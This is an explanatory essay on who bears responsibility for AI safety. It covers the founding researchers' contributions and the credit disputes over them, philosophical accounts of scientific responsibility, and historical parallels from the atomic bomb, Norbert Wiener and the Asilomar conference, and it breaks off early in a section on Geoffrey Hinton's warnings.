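# Who is responsible for the safety of AI: founding researchers, laboratories and policymakers

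## Who built modern AI, and what it means to be responsible for it

Modern artificial intelligence (AI) is based on neural networks, which are computer programs whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of adjustable numbers. A training procedure sets these numbers by working through examples. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun get most of the public credit for making such networks useful. They are the field's founders, as distinct from the company founders who later built businesses on their methods. Hinton and Bengio now warn that AI could do enormous harm. Their worst fear is existential risk, the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses control of its future. LeCun thinks such fears are misplaced.

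The warnings revive an old question in the ethics of science about whether someone who helped make a dangerous thing possible owes the world more than other people do. Such a duty is a special responsibility, which a person has because of what they did, know or can do, in addition to the duties everyone has. Founders may have this responsibility, but so may frontier laboratories, the companies that train the most capable models (including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind), because they decide whether to release a system. Governments may have it too, because they can permit or forbid those decisions.

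### What the founders did

In a neural network, an input passes through layers of simple units to become an output, and each connection between units has a strength, its weight. Training has to find out, for every weight, whether a small increase would make the network's error larger or smaller. Backpropagation is an efficient way to calculate this. Take a very small network with input x, one hidden unit h = f(w₁x), one output y = g(w₂h), and an error L that depends on y. The chain rule of calculus gives

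∂L/∂w₂ = (∂L/∂y) · (∂y/∂w₂)

∂L/∂w₁ = (∂L/∂y) · (∂y/∂h) · (∂h/∂w₁)

The factor ∂L/∂y occurs in both lines. The algorithm therefore starts at the output, calculates the shared factors once, and carries them back layer by layer. It then moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the error, w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w, where η sets the size of the step, and goes on to the next example. Reusing the shared factors saves little computation with two weights, but it makes training possible with a billion.

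In 1986 Hinton, David Rumelhart and Ronald Williams showed that a network trained by backpropagation forms its own internal representations of the data. ACM (2019), the computing society that gives the Turing Award, lists this first among Hinton's achievements. For LeCun it lists convolutional networks, in which one small set of weights scans every part of an image, so that a shape learned in one corner can be recognised anywhere. In the late 1980s he trained such a network on pictures of handwritten digits. For Bengio the list includes a 2000 paper that represented the meanings of words as long lists of numbers, and a form of attention, a mechanism that lets a network weigh which parts of its input matter most at each step. Attention first improved machine translation and later became the core of the Transformer, the 2017 design used in today's language models. In 2012 Hinton and his students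 Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever convinced the sceptics by entering a convolutional network in ImageNet, a contest in recognising objects in photographs, and almost halving the error rate.

In March 2019, ACM announced that the three men had won the 2018 Turing Award, which carries a million dollars and which people in computing often compare to a Nobel Prize. On 8 October 2024, the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences awarded Hinton and John Hopfield of Princeton the Nobel Prize in Physics for early work that helped make it possible for neural networks to learn from data (*They trained artificial neural networks using physics*, 2024). Newspapers had called Hinton the godfather of the field for years, but after the Nobel he could also expect a hearing from people unfamiliar with his research.

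### The quarrel over credit

The most persistent critic of this account of who did what is Jürgen Schmidhuber, scientific director of the Swiss AI laboratory IDSIA and a neural-network researcher of the same era. In his *Annotated History of Modern AI and Deep Learning* (2022), he traces a precursor of backpropagation to Henry Kelley's 1960 work in control theory. He credits Seppo Linnainmaa with first publishing the general method, in 1970, and Paul Werbos with proposing it for neural networks in 1982. He treats the famous demonstration by Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams as an experimental analysis of a known method.

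Schmidhuber disputes the rest of the list too. He credits Kunihiko Fukushima (1979) with the basic convolutional design and LeCun's team only with improving it. He points out that his own group's network, DanNet, won four image contests in 2011 and 2012, before the ImageNet victory, and he dates a relative of the Transformer to a paper he published in 1991. In March 2025, replying on a mailing list to the *IAIFI Research Panel* announcement (2025), he called the physics award a Nobel Prize "for plagiarism". He has a personal stake in the dispute, since several of the inventions he considers neglected are his own. In *Five Months in Munich*, akmaier takes a more even view of the credit for attention, holding that the early work was real and that the 2017 paper made a different but also important contribution by finding the particular combination of parts that worked at scale.

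The two sides disagree less about backpropagation than their tone suggests. Synced's *Who Invented Backpropagation?* (2020) reports Hinton's reply in an earlier round of the dispute, over a Japanese prize. He wrote that he had never claimed to have invented the method, that Rumelhart had invented it independently, long after people in other fields, and that their 1986 paper had failed to cite predecessors they did not know about. He did claim to have shown clearly that the method could learn interesting internal representations, and he said this made it popular. *Deep learning applied to computational mechanics* (2022), a review, cites an interview published in 2018 in which he had already confirmed that many people invented the method before him.

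If responsibility for AI tracked credit for inventing it, the heaviest share would fall on Linnainmaa, who found a quick way to compute derivatives as a student in 1970. It is hard to take seriously the idea that this makes him answerable for chatbots. Schmidhuber's own earlier survey, *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* (2014), acknowledges that Linnainmaa's master's thesis did not refer to neural networks. Liu, in *backstory of backpropagation*, describes his position as "priority but no paternity" and adds that the thesis was in Finnish and never published.

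Influence is a better guide to responsibility than being first to invent a method. Schmidhuber himself holds that the inventor of a method should get credit for inventing it and the popularizer for popularizing it, and responsibility can be divided in much the same way. An unused algorithm endangers nobody, so if the danger comes from wide adoption, the people who brought that about bear more responsibility than the inventors. Hinton's modest account of his achievement therefore leaves him more open to blame than a grander one would.

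Fame is also a poor guide because Hinton's most famous prize, the Nobel, was not for his largest causal contribution. In the mailing-list exchange *Some scientific history that I experienced relevant to the recent Nobel Prizes* (October 2024), a participant observed that the citation honours him for the Boltzmann machine and not for backpropagation. The Boltzmann machine, a network he invented with Terrence Sejnowski in 1983, plays little part in current language models.

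### Looking back and looking forward

Some of the confusion about what founders owe arises because "responsibility" has two meanings. Backward-looking responsibility means being answerable for something already done, through blame, apology or liability. Forward-looking responsibility means having a duty to prevent or repair a harm, whether or not one is to blame for it. If a pipe bursts in an empty flat, the plumber who fitted it badly is answerable for the damage, and the neighbour with the spare key has a duty to go in and turn off the water, even though she did not fit the pipe.

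Blame for past work and a duty to act now can each exist without the other. A founder may be blameless for publishing in 1986 and still have a duty to act now. The replaceability argument, that someone else would have done the same work soon afterwards, is a defence against blame, but even if it succeeds, it doesn't change that duty. So a founder who says "I regret nothing" and a founder who says "I must do something" don't necessarily contradict each other.

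People who argue about AI commonly give five reasons why one person might bear a special responsibility that another does not. Some of these reasons are much stronger than others.

Causal contribution is the most familiar basis for responsibility. A driver who hits a cyclist must stop and help, even if the cyclist swerved without warning. If help has already arrived, other motorists may drive on, but that driver may not. The founders' causal contribution is real but hard to measure. ACM itself acknowledged that powerful graphics chips and very large datasets, neither of which the three created, significantly advanced what they had begun.

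People are also more to blame for harm they could foresee. The low standing of neural networks only partly excuses the founders' early work, because the founders themselves expected the approach to succeed. According to Communications of the ACM's *Neural Net Worth*, neural networks were in disrepute when Hinton began graduate study in Edinburgh in 1972. By the early 2000s, the founders still belonged to a small group that believed in them. Someone who spends decades trying to make machines learn can say that he misjudged how soon it would happen, or that he never thought through what would follow, but he cannot easily say that success itself surprised him. A researcher might also have suspected after 2012 what he could not have known in 1986, so each later paper or job needs its own assessment.

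Expertise creates duties even when the expert did not cause the danger. A doctor on an aeroplane must help a passenger who collapses, though she did not make him ill. Dent (2018), in *Ethical Considerations for AI Researchers*, applies the same reasoning to software that advises judges and hiring managers. The people who buy such tools generally cannot assess the models inside them, so Dent concludes that those who have the information must be candid about it. This duty to inform falls on every competent researcher, so it does not single out the founders, nor does it make them experts in legislation. How far others should trust their forecasts of unprecedented disasters is a question of epistemic authority, the degree to which a person's word is a good reason for others to believe it.

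Having benefited from the work is a weaker ground for responsibility. Someone who inherits a house bought with stolen money owes something to the victims, although he stole nothing. The founders have certainly benefited. Hinton and Hopfield shared 11 million Swedish kronor equally, according to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2024). Google funded the Turing prize money, and at the time of that award Hinton was a vice-president at Google and LeCun at Facebook. But the heir owes a debt because the money was stolen, and honest payment for honest work creates no such debt. Whether the founders owe one depends on a judgement about their work, which the benefit alone cannot settle. If benefit does create responsibility, it also does so for shareholders, whose gains are far larger than any prize.

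The fifth ground is power to act, as in the case of the neighbour with the spare key. She has the duty because she can carry it out and others cannot, or not in time. A founder's power lies mostly in being heard, so it is considerable in a parliamentary committee but slight in a data centre. The prizes matter here because they change what the prizewinner can do, even though they prove little about who caused what.

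Contributing to a harm and being able to foresee it are mainly grounds for blame, while expertise and the power to act are grounds for duties about the future. The case for blaming the founding researchers for what they did is therefore much weaker than the case that they should act now. An argument that they have a special duty is better based on what they know and whom they can reach.

### Many hands, and the scientist's role

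Even where blame is deserved, there may be too many people to blame. Control theorists, graduate students, chip designers, the people who labelled photographs, managers, investors and customers all had a part in getting from the chain rule to a product on a phone. In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands. So many people contribute to a government's decisions, he wrote, that it is hard, even in principle, to say who is morally responsible for the outcome. Thompson kept responsibility personal, asking of each official whether they had contributed to the outcome and whether ignorance or compulsion excused them. He rejected two common answers. One puts all the responsibility on the person at the top of the hierarchy, who often did not know what subordinates were doing. The other spreads it over the whole organisation, so that no one in particular has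 to answer for anything.

Dent describes the case of a man who died in 2016 while driving a Tesla in computer-assisted mode, in conditions its makers had not designed it for. One American safety agency found no defect in the software, which implied that the driver was responsible. A second agency concluded that the automatic controls had played a major role, because the car had let him use them where he should not have. Responsibility is even harder to assign for a general-purpose model, which involves more people and has uses nobody can list in advance.

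Under Thompson's approach, each person answers for their own contribution, so the shares of responsibility need not add up to a fixed total, and one party's guilt does not reduce another's. A laboratory that releases an unsafe system and a researcher whose 1986 paper it built on cannot lessen their own blame by pointing to each other. For duties about the future, the danger is instead that everyone can wait for someone better placed to go first.

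A scientist might reply that none of this is her business, and that her only professional duty is to do sound science, with honest data, valid methods and open publication. The biologist Lewis Wolpert made this case in a 1999 essay on whether science is dangerous. He argued that knowledge is neutral and that ethical problems begin when people apply it in technology. This position is stronger than its critics usually allow. Researchers often cannot predict who will use a result or for what. They have no training in weighing social consequences and no mandate from voters to do so. If they suppressed every finding that might do harm, they would also suppress the findings that cure people. It is also sensible to divide the labour, so that scientists discover, engineers build and legislators set limits.

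The philosopher Heather Douglas gave the best-known answer, in a 2003 article on the moral responsibilities of scientists and then in her 2009 book *Science, Policy, and the Value-Free Ideal*. She distinguishes role responsibilities, which come with a job, from the general responsibilities of any adult. General responsibilities include not being reckless, which means knowingly creating an unreasonable risk, or negligent, which means creating one through a failure to think. Role responsibilities, she holds, are obligations "over and above the general responsibilities we all share". They can displace general responsibilities only where an institution has arranged for someone else to meet them, much as a defence lawyer may argue for one side because a court provides a prosecutor and a judge.

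Science has no such arrangement. No one else has the job of considering the consequences of a researcher's work, and an outsider often could not do it, because only people working at the forefront of a subject can foresee those consequences. Society could create overseers with the necessary knowledge and authority, but they would have to follow research closely and intervene in it. Douglas argues that scientists who want to keep their autonomy must therefore accept responsibility for considering the consequences themselves.

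This seems decisive against a complete exemption. But it requires less of scientists than it may appear to, because negligence depends on what a reasonable person in the same position would have foreseen, and scientists are naturally compared with their peers. None of Linnainmaa's peers in 1970 would have foreseen anything alarming. Researchers who train large models today work among colleagues who constantly discuss the risks, so they cannot claim that the risks never occurred to them.

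### The dead zone of accountability

Kou, Calacci and Lin (2025), in *Dead Zone of Accountability*, apply Douglas's distinction to machine learning. They examine what they call social claims, statements in research papers that a method will benefit people or do something useful in the world. Such claims attract money and influence, but the people who make them face no consequences when the claims turn out to be false. Kou and colleagues contrast published descriptions of face recognition as convenient, or close to human performance, with the case of Robert Williams, whom American police wrongly arrested after a face-recognition error. People can investigate the police and sue the supplier, but there is no procedure for holding researchers responsible for what their papers claimed.

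They define a dead zone of accountability as a part of the research system, such as a method, a norm or a way of measuring success, that resists scrutiny. To show what is missing, they use the political scientist Mark Bovens's account, in which accountability requires an actor who must explain and justify their conduct, and a forum that can question the actor, pass judgement and impose consequences. Machine-learning researchers answer to reviewers, who mostly check whether a model scores better than its rivals on standard tests. The people whom the technology affects have no forum in which to question researchers.

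Researchers defend the gap in several ways. Some say that judging social effects is not the job of machine-learning scientists. Kou and colleagues reply that there is a middle ground between doing everything and doing nothing, and that nobody is asking computer scientists to become sociologists. Others fear that outside demands would cripple free inquiry. In response, Kou and colleagues cite the AIDS activists of the 1980s, who objected to drug trials on uniform groups of patients. Their pressure led scientists to develop a second valid way of running trials, closer to clinical practice, alongside the conventional one. Others suggest deleting the promises from the papers, but Kou and colleagues think this would change little, since funders and readers would still assume that the work is useful. Some also object that no one can trace an injury back to a sentence in a paper. Kou and colleagues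 accept that the path is obscure but deny that this excuses inaction.

They propose a mild remedy. Researchers should state social claims openly and defend them with evidence, as they would any other claim to knowledge, and the field should catalogue the kinds of social claim and the evidence that suits each. The ethical reason they give for assigning this task to researchers as well as to the engineers downstream is that general-purpose methods postpone the difficult decisions and leave other people to live with the results. Their practical reason is that researchers have the power to act, because they choose the projects, designs and tests and shape how the public talks about the technology.

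This argument is normative, and Kou and colleagues leave the work of tracing actual harms to actual claims for later. It also fits the founders' case imperfectly. Kou and colleagues object to methods that do less than their inventors promised, whereas Hinton and Bengio fear methods that do too much. Kou and colleagues are even impatient with critics who dwell on systems that work too well while real ones fail at basic tasks. Failure at basic tasks describes the face-recognition software in their examples better than the newest language models. But a warning is also a claim about society, and if a promise of benefit needs evidence, so does a prediction of catastrophe, even from a Nobel laureate. The philosopher Silk (2023) made roughly this complaint in *Should AI Development Be Stopped?* when Hinton first spoke out. He applauded researchers who take their moral responsibilities seriously,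 then asked what exactly it means to lose control of AI and how a chatbot could lead to that. If founders have a duty to speak, it includes a duty to answer such questions.

### Who controls what

Founding researchers have the knowledge to explain how AI systems work and the standing to say in public what employees may prefer to say in private. They can also choose what to study next, and sign a letter or endorse a bill. But they cannot stop a training run at a company they do not work for. When Hinton left Google in 2023, he gained the freedom to speak but gave up whatever influence he had inside the company. Founding researchers who hold senior posts at laboratories have the duties of both positions.

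Laboratories decide how large a model to train and on what data, which tests it must pass, who may use it and when to withdraw it. Several of the grounds for responsibility apply to them: they are the most direct cause of what the model does, they have the best information about it before release, they collect the revenue, and they can stop. Competition makes stopping expensive but not impossible. A company that justifies continuing by pointing to its rivals is making a version of the replaceability argument, that someone else would do it anyway, and has a commercial motive for making it.

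Only governments can compel companies to run a test or hand over a document, fine them, or forbid a release, and they can bind all competitors at once. But they often lack the knowledge to decide what to require. Dent cites two researchers who sent 42 open-records requests to authorities in 23 American states, asking about the predictive software that officials used to make decisions. Only one jurisdiction could explain the algorithms and how the developers had arrived at them. Some of the others had signed agreements with vendors that prevented disclosure, and many seemed not to think they needed to know. A government in that position can set terms for the laboratories, but it must first learn what terms to set, either from the laboratories or from researchers independent of them.

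## Earlier scientists who took responsibility: atomic physicists, Norbert Wiener and the Asilomar conference

Scientists advised governments about dangerous discoveries long before AI, with uneven results. In 1945, physicists tried to influence how the United States used the atomic bomb. They failed, though some later had more success with arms control. In 1947, the mathematician Norbert Wiener refused to help with guided missiles, but this changed hardly anything. In 1974, molecular biologists suspended some of their experiments until they could agree on safety rules, and within two years the American government had issued rules based on theirs.

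### The physicists and the bomb

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, joined the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme to build the atomic bomb, because he feared that Germany would build one first. In *Rotblat Account*, he recalled his shock in March 1944 when General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, said over dinner that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets, then America's allies. By the end of the year it was clear that the Germans had given up trying to build a bomb. Rotblat asked to leave, and on Christmas Eve he sailed for Britain. In *Retrospective*, Holdren calls him the only scientist to leave the project on moral grounds.

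The work went on without Rotblat. His departure could not set an example, because the chief of intelligence at Los Alamos insisted that he tell no one why he was going. Security agents had compiled a thick file on him and claimed that he planned to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the secrets of the bomb. He easily refuted the claim, but he had broken a security rule by meeting someone in Santa Fe, which made him vulnerable. He agreed to say that he was going because he was worried about his wife, whom he had left in Poland.

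Forty years later Rotblat tried to explain why his colleagues had stayed. The reason he heard most often was that they were curious whether their calculations were right, and meant to wait until after the test to join the debate about using the bomb. Some believed it would save American lives by ending the war with Japan. Others feared for their careers. But Rotblat thought all these people together were a minority, and that most scientists were content to let others decide how their work would be used. He was not sure he would do better himself in another war.

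At the project's Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago, some scientists stayed and tried to change the decision from inside. On 11 June 1945 a committee of seven, chaired by the Nobel laureate James Franck, completed a secret report for the government. In *The Franck Report*, Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945) disclaimed any authority on national policy but felt a duty to speak because they knew of a grave danger of which "the rest of mankind is unaware". This is an unusually strong form of the argument from expertise, because secrecy laws prevented almost everyone else from learning the facts.

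Franck and colleagues argued mostly on strategic grounds. Secrecy could protect the United States for a few years at most, because the basic physics was common knowledge. Cornering the supply of uranium would not work either, because the Soviet Union probably had large deposits. Only an international agreement could prevent an arms race, and a surprise attack on Japan might destroy the trust that such an agreement required. They therefore proposed first demonstrating the bomb to representatives of the United Nations, in a desert or on a barren island. If Japan still refused to surrender, the United States might use the bomb against it with the approval of the United Nations and the American public.

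Franck and colleagues also argued that the United States had reason to hold back even if agreement was hopeless. If an arms race was inevitable, delaying its start would let the United States build a much larger stockpile while other countries were still unsure whether the bomb worked. They estimated that other nations might need three or four years to overcome the American head start. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima.

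The advice came too late. On 1 June the Interim Committee, which advised the president on the bomb, had concluded that the United States should use it against Japan as soon as possible and without warning, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017). The scientists also disagreed among themselves, so a government that wanted to use the bomb could cite physicists at least as eminent as Franck. On 16 June the committee's four scientific advisers, who included Robert Oppenheimer and Enrico Fermi, reported that they could propose no technical demonstration likely to end the war.

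Leo Szilard, a member of Franck's committee, had already taken a memorandum that spring to James Byrnes, soon to be Secretary of State. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, Byrnes refused to pass it on to President Truman. Szilard then drafted a petition, dated 17 July 1945, the day after the first test explosion. He and 69 others signed it, including the physicist Eugene Wigner, research assistants and a technician.

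Szilard (1945), in *A Petition to the President of the United States*, asked Truman not to use the atomic bomb unless he had published the surrender terms in detail and Japan had refused them, and even then to weigh the moral responsibilities involved. He left out strategy because, as he explained in *Petition Request from Szilard to Edward Teller* (1945), arguments from expediency could be made on both sides and needed a longer analysis than a petition could give. He also told colleagues, in *Szilard Petition, cover letter, July 4, 1945*, that people widely condemned Germans for their silence under the Nazis, and that scientists who kept silent about the bomb would have less excuse.

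Truman probably never saw the petition, and the first bomb fell on Hiroshima on 6 August. Lists in the same archive file, which seem to date from late 1945 and late 1946, sort the signers into "Important" and "Not Important", and often give the date a signer's employment ended. Gene Dannen, who published the documents, concludes that officials used the lists to retaliate. This is plausible, but he inferred it from the lists themselves.

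### From the manifesto to arms control

After the war Rotblat moved into medical physics so that he could decide how others used his work. He also helped found the Atomic Scientists Association in Britain and organised its Atom Train, a travelling exhibition about nuclear energy. Through these activities he came to work with the philosopher Bertrand Russell. In July 1955 Russell published a manifesto that Albert Einstein had signed shortly before his death. Its eleven signatories, nearly all of them scientists, warned that a war with hydrogen bombs might end the human race. They urged governments to settle their disputes peacefully and called on scientists to meet and assess the danger.

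The first such meeting took place in 1957 in Pugwash, a village in Nova Scotia, with 22 participants from both sides of the Cold War. Participants in the Pugwash conferences came as private individuals and met behind closed doors, so they could discuss ideas that a diplomat could not safely raise. Some also advised their own governments and could take the ideas home over a period of years, whereas Szilard had only weeks for his petition.

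Historians give Pugwash some credit for the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere and for the 1972 treaty that limited missile defences. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista argued in *Unarmed Forces* (1999) that contacts of this kind helped change Soviet policy on both subjects. How much they mattered is hard to say, because the Cuban missile crisis and public alarm about fallout also pushed governments towards a test ban. In 1995 Rotblat and Pugwash shared the Nobel Peace Prize for their efforts to reduce the role of nuclear arms. By then several states had built large arsenals, as Franck's committee had feared.

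### Wiener's refusal

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. During the Second World War he developed a prototype for an automatic anti-aircraft gun. *Norbert Wiener's politics and the history of cybernetics* (Triclot, 2006) describes the whole discipline as a by-product of the war. When a researcher at an aircraft company asked Wiener for a copy of a wartime paper that would help with guided missiles, he declined, and the *Atlantic Monthly* published his reply in January 1947.

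Wiener (1947), in *A Scientist Rebels*, acknowledged that scholars customarily give information to anyone who seriously asks for it, but he thought this custom was no longer innocent after Hiroshima and Nagasaki. He argued that the atomic scientists had given unlimited power to the people they least trusted with it, and that spreading information about a weapon made its use practically certain. He also believed that guided missiles could only kill foreign civilians indiscriminately and would protect nobody at home. That claim would have been much harder to make about his own work on anti-aircraft guns.

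Wiener generally opposed secrecy. He warned that if the military's wartime restrictions on discussion among scientists continued in peacetime, they would make scientists wholly irresponsible and eventually kill science. He objected to who imposed the restrictions, writing, "I will not accept a censorship in which I do not participate."

The obvious objection is that one refusal changes nothing. The government owned the paper, and Wiener admitted that the company could get it with enough effort, so his protest could only be a formality. Fenwick (1947), in *Pure Science*, a column in the American socialist newspaper *Labor Action*, called the refusal honourable but of limited use, and said that Wiener's critics had lower moral standards but more consistent logic.

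Wiener could defend his refusal in two ways. He did not want to take part in bombing defenceless people, and a person can reasonably refuse to take part in a wrong that will happen anyway. Refusing on these grounds protected his conscience whatever anyone else did. It also let him raise the question in public, and he drew other scientists' attention to the letter so that they could decide for themselves what to do in his position. This could slow the missile programme only if enough people followed him, and too few ever did.

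A year later Wiener had a harder problem, because the technology was now his own subject. A passage from *Cybernetics*, reprinted as *The Dilemma of a Scientist in the Age of Cybernetics* (1948), describes the fast computer as an ideal central nervous system for automatic machinery, with artificial sense organs for input and motors for output. He expected such machinery to devalue routine mental work, much as earlier machines had devalued muscle. But he didn't propose to suppress it, because he thought that if responsible researchers withdrew, the field would pass to the least responsible engineers. The best that responsible researchers could do, in his view, was to make sure the public understood what was coming. This was a version of the replaceability argument, though Wiener used it to justify warning people and not to excuse himself.

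He acted on this in August 1949, when he wrote to Walter Reuther, the head of the American car workers' union. In *Father of Cybernetics Norbert Wiener's Letter to UAW President Walter Reuther* (1949), he warned of factories without employees and guessed that a critical situation would arise within ten to twenty years. He told Reuther that he had declined to advise a large company on the equipment for them. The same year, the *New York Times* asked him for an essay on the coming machine age, then asked for a rewrite, but never published it. The essay lay in an archive until 2012, as dusan (2013) recounts in *Norbert Wiener*. The mass unemployment he feared did not arrive within twenty years. His expert understanding of the machines did not enable him to predict how quickly an economy would adopt them.

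### The biologists' pause

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from one organism to DNA from another, making what they called recombinant DNA. Paul Berg of Stanford was working with a monkey virus that carried tumour genes. Robert Pollack, a colleague at the Cold Spring Harbor laboratory, heard of his plans and pointed out that the usual laboratory bacterium, *E. coli*, also lives in the human gut. If it picked up the virus's genes, it might carry them into laboratory workers. Berg could not rule this out, so he put off the next stage of the work, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

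In 1973 Stanley Cohen, Herbert Boyer and others inserted a gene for antibiotic resistance into *E. coli*, which copied and used it. Alarmed colleagues asked the National Academy of Sciences to look into the risks, and the Academy turned to Berg. On 26 July 1974 he and ten others, including Cohen, Boyer and James Watson, published a letter in *Science*, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974). They asked scientists everywhere to defer two types of experiment: those that would give bacteria new antibiotic resistance or the ability to make toxins, and those that would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. They also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, to set up an advisory committee, and called for an international meeting.

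The signatories admitted that their concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that worthwhile experiments would have to wait. Many scientists protested, but the National Library of Medicine reports that everyone observed the moratorium. According to Time's *Doomsday*, scientists had not attempted such self-policing since 1939, when a few physicists asked colleagues to stop publishing atomic data that might help Germany.

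The meeting took place at the Asilomar conference centre in California on 24–27 February 1975. The *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference* puts attendance at 155, with 83 people from American research, government and industrial institutions, 51 from similar organisations abroad, and 21 from the news media. The organisers invited people who were doing or planning recombinant research, experts on its hazards, and others whom the session chairmen chose. On the last day the participants debated a draft statement section by section and voted by show of hands. An overwhelming majority agreed that most of the research could resume with suitable precautions.

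The central principle was that containment should match the estimated risk as closely as possible. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975), in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, set out four levels and a short list of experiments that nobody should yet attempt:

| Estimated risk | Main precautions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Laboratory coats, no eating or drinking, prompt disinfection | Joining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature |
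| Low | No pipetting by mouth, restricted access, safety cabinets for work that makes aerosols | Joining DNA from bacteria that do not normally exchange genes |
| Moderate | Gloves, negative air pressure, hosts that multiply poorly outside the laboratory | Putting random fragments of mammal DNA into bacteria |
| High | Air locks, showers, treatment of air and waste, rigorously tested weakened hosts | Making a highly virulent human pathogen resistant to a useful antibiotic |
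| Too high for existing facilities | Defer the experiment | Copying toxin genes or DNA from highly dangerous pathogens |

Physical barriers keep an organism in the room, and biological barriers, such as the use of weakened strains, make it unlikely to survive if it gets out. If one bacterium in a thousand escaped and one escaped bacterium in 100 million survived, one in 100 billion would both escape and survive. The Asilomar participants thought that weakened strains could make the work safer by many orders of magnitude.

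An NIH committee turned the Asilomar recommendations into guidelines, which the NIH issued in July 1976. The guidelines assigned each experiment a level of physical containment, from P1 (ordinary good practice) to P4 (air locks and showers), and a level of biological containment, from EK1 to EK3. EK1 meant the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*. EK2 meant an altered strain of which about one bacterium in 100 million should survive outside the laboratory, and EK3 meant that researchers had also confirmed the strain's safety by feeding it to animals. Legislators proposed laws to control the research during the 1970s, but none passed. The NIH funded most of the work and could withhold money from anyone who ignored its rules, but this gave it little power over companies that paid for their own research.

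### What the biologists left out

Some critics think Asilomar succeeded by avoiding the difficult questions. *CRISPR Democracy*, in Issues in Science and Technology, describes how the scientists narrowed the discussion to the risk they understood best, an organism escaping from a laboratory. They did not consider the deliberate release of modified organisms, and nobody from the developing world was there to ask about the effects on farmers. Both subjects later became central to bitter disputes over genetically modified crops. Senator Edward Kennedy complained that the scientists "were making public policy. And they were making it in private."

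The organisers' report lists a session on ethical and legal concerns, so *CRISPR Democracy* goes slightly too far in also saying that ethics was explicitly off the agenda. But the public had no vote, and at least one organiser wanted to keep the government out too. GMWatch, which campaigns against genetically modified food, quotes David Baltimore as telling an audience in 1974 that the meeting was a way of "avoiding governmental responses", which he expected to be too restrictive.

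The Asilomar organisers also excluded biological weapons, on the grounds that a 1972 convention already covered the subject, according to the South Seattle Emerald's *Scientists Came Together to Set Biosafety Standards at Asilomar* (2025), which summarises an essay by the historian Matthew Cobb. Containment rules could not have dealt with deliberate misuse, and three Soviet participants concealed their links to their country's weapons programme, which intended to use the new techniques.

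The biologists' defenders reply that they acted before anyone had been hurt and partly against their own interests. Peterson (2010), in *Asilomar Conference on Laboratory Precautions When Conducting Recombinant DNA Research*, quotes Berg as recalling that the public first heard of the danger from the scientists doing the research, which he considered historic. The guidelines could also be revised, and within a few years experience suggested that the risks were minimal. The historian Susan Wright, whom Peterson also quotes, argues that the NIH dismantled the controls without knowing enough about the hazards. The absence of a disaster does not show whether the precautions worked or were unnecessary.

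The defence is convincing on laboratory accidents. Biologists knew how to contain bacteria, and it would have been foolish to wait for an accident before acting. The critics have the better case on everything else, because being able to judge whether a germ will escape does not give anyone special authority over what farmers should grow.

### Why the results differed

Berg and his colleagues acted soon after the new technique appeared, while few laboratories could use it. Franck's committee wrote its report five weeks before the first bomb test, after years of work and enormous spending on the project. Rotblat had left it earlier, but alone and without protesting publicly.

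Timing mattered less than control, however. The biologists could stop the dangerous experiments because they were the people doing them. By 1945 the army controlled the bombs, and the physicists could only appeal to the government. Wiener had no control over the missiles or the paper. Governments that want to control a technology can do so more easily when it depends on a material they can restrict. Franck and colleagues suggested rationing uranium ore, because every bomb programme needed large quantities of it. Bacteria and enzymes offer no comparable bottleneck, so the rules for recombinant DNA depended on goodwill and NIH grants.

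Governments adopted the proposals that served their own interests. The Asilomar statement gave the NIH rules that it could attach to its funding, and most of the research could resume. Franck's committee wanted the United States to give up a military advantage during a war, and Szilard wanted conditions on the use of the atomic bomb. Governments had their own reasons to sign the later nuclear treaties. Wiener did not offer any government a policy to adopt.

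Commercial interests were small in 1945, but at Asilomar they were larger than most participants knew. *A Scientific Reckoning Returns* (Cernea Clark, 2025) notes that Cohen and Boyer, who both signed the 1974 letter, had invented a technique on which their universities applied for a patent that year. The South Seattle Emerald reports that one of the organisers, a Stanford researcher, discovered the application and kept quiet, for fear that people would think the meeting was meant to lift the moratorium so that the inventors could profit. The patent eventually earned about $255 million. In 2001 Berg wrote that the Asilomar model would be less successful by then, partly because economic self-interest so often complicated the issues. That year Alexander Capron and Renie Schapiro, also in Peterson's collection, doubted that anyone could still convene an unbiased group of scientists to consider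 genetic technologies. Even if such a group urged strong restraints, they wrote, other scientists might suspect its members of trying to hold back a competing technology.

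## Geoffrey Hinton: regret, duty and the use of a reputation

Unlike the biologists of 1974, Geoffrey Hinton could not pause the research that worried him. When he began to warn about AI in the spring of 2023, he was 75, and engineers at many companies were training models with methods he had helped to establish. If he stopped working, nobody else would have to. He has since said that he has a duty to use his enormous reputation, but that he does not feel especially guilty.

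### A danger for later

For most of his career, Hinton thought dangerous AI was a distant problem. In Nobel Prize Outreach's *Transcript from an interview with Geoffrey Hinton*, recorded in December 2024, he said he had always thought that superintelligence, meaning AI more intelligent than people, was a long way off, and that the task for the present was just to make the systems more intelligent. He had told the *New York Times* in 2023 that he used to think superintelligence was 30 to 50 years away, or even longer.

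His colleagues' scorn made this attitude easy to hold, since someone who spends decades arguing that his machines will work has little occasion to consider the dangers if they do. In WBUR's *The ‘Godfather of AI’ says we can’t afford to get it wrong* (2025), he recalled that most people in AI thought a network could never learn anything complicated if it started with random connection strengths. Footage from the late 1980s shows people in a television studio laughing at him for believing that computers might one day think.

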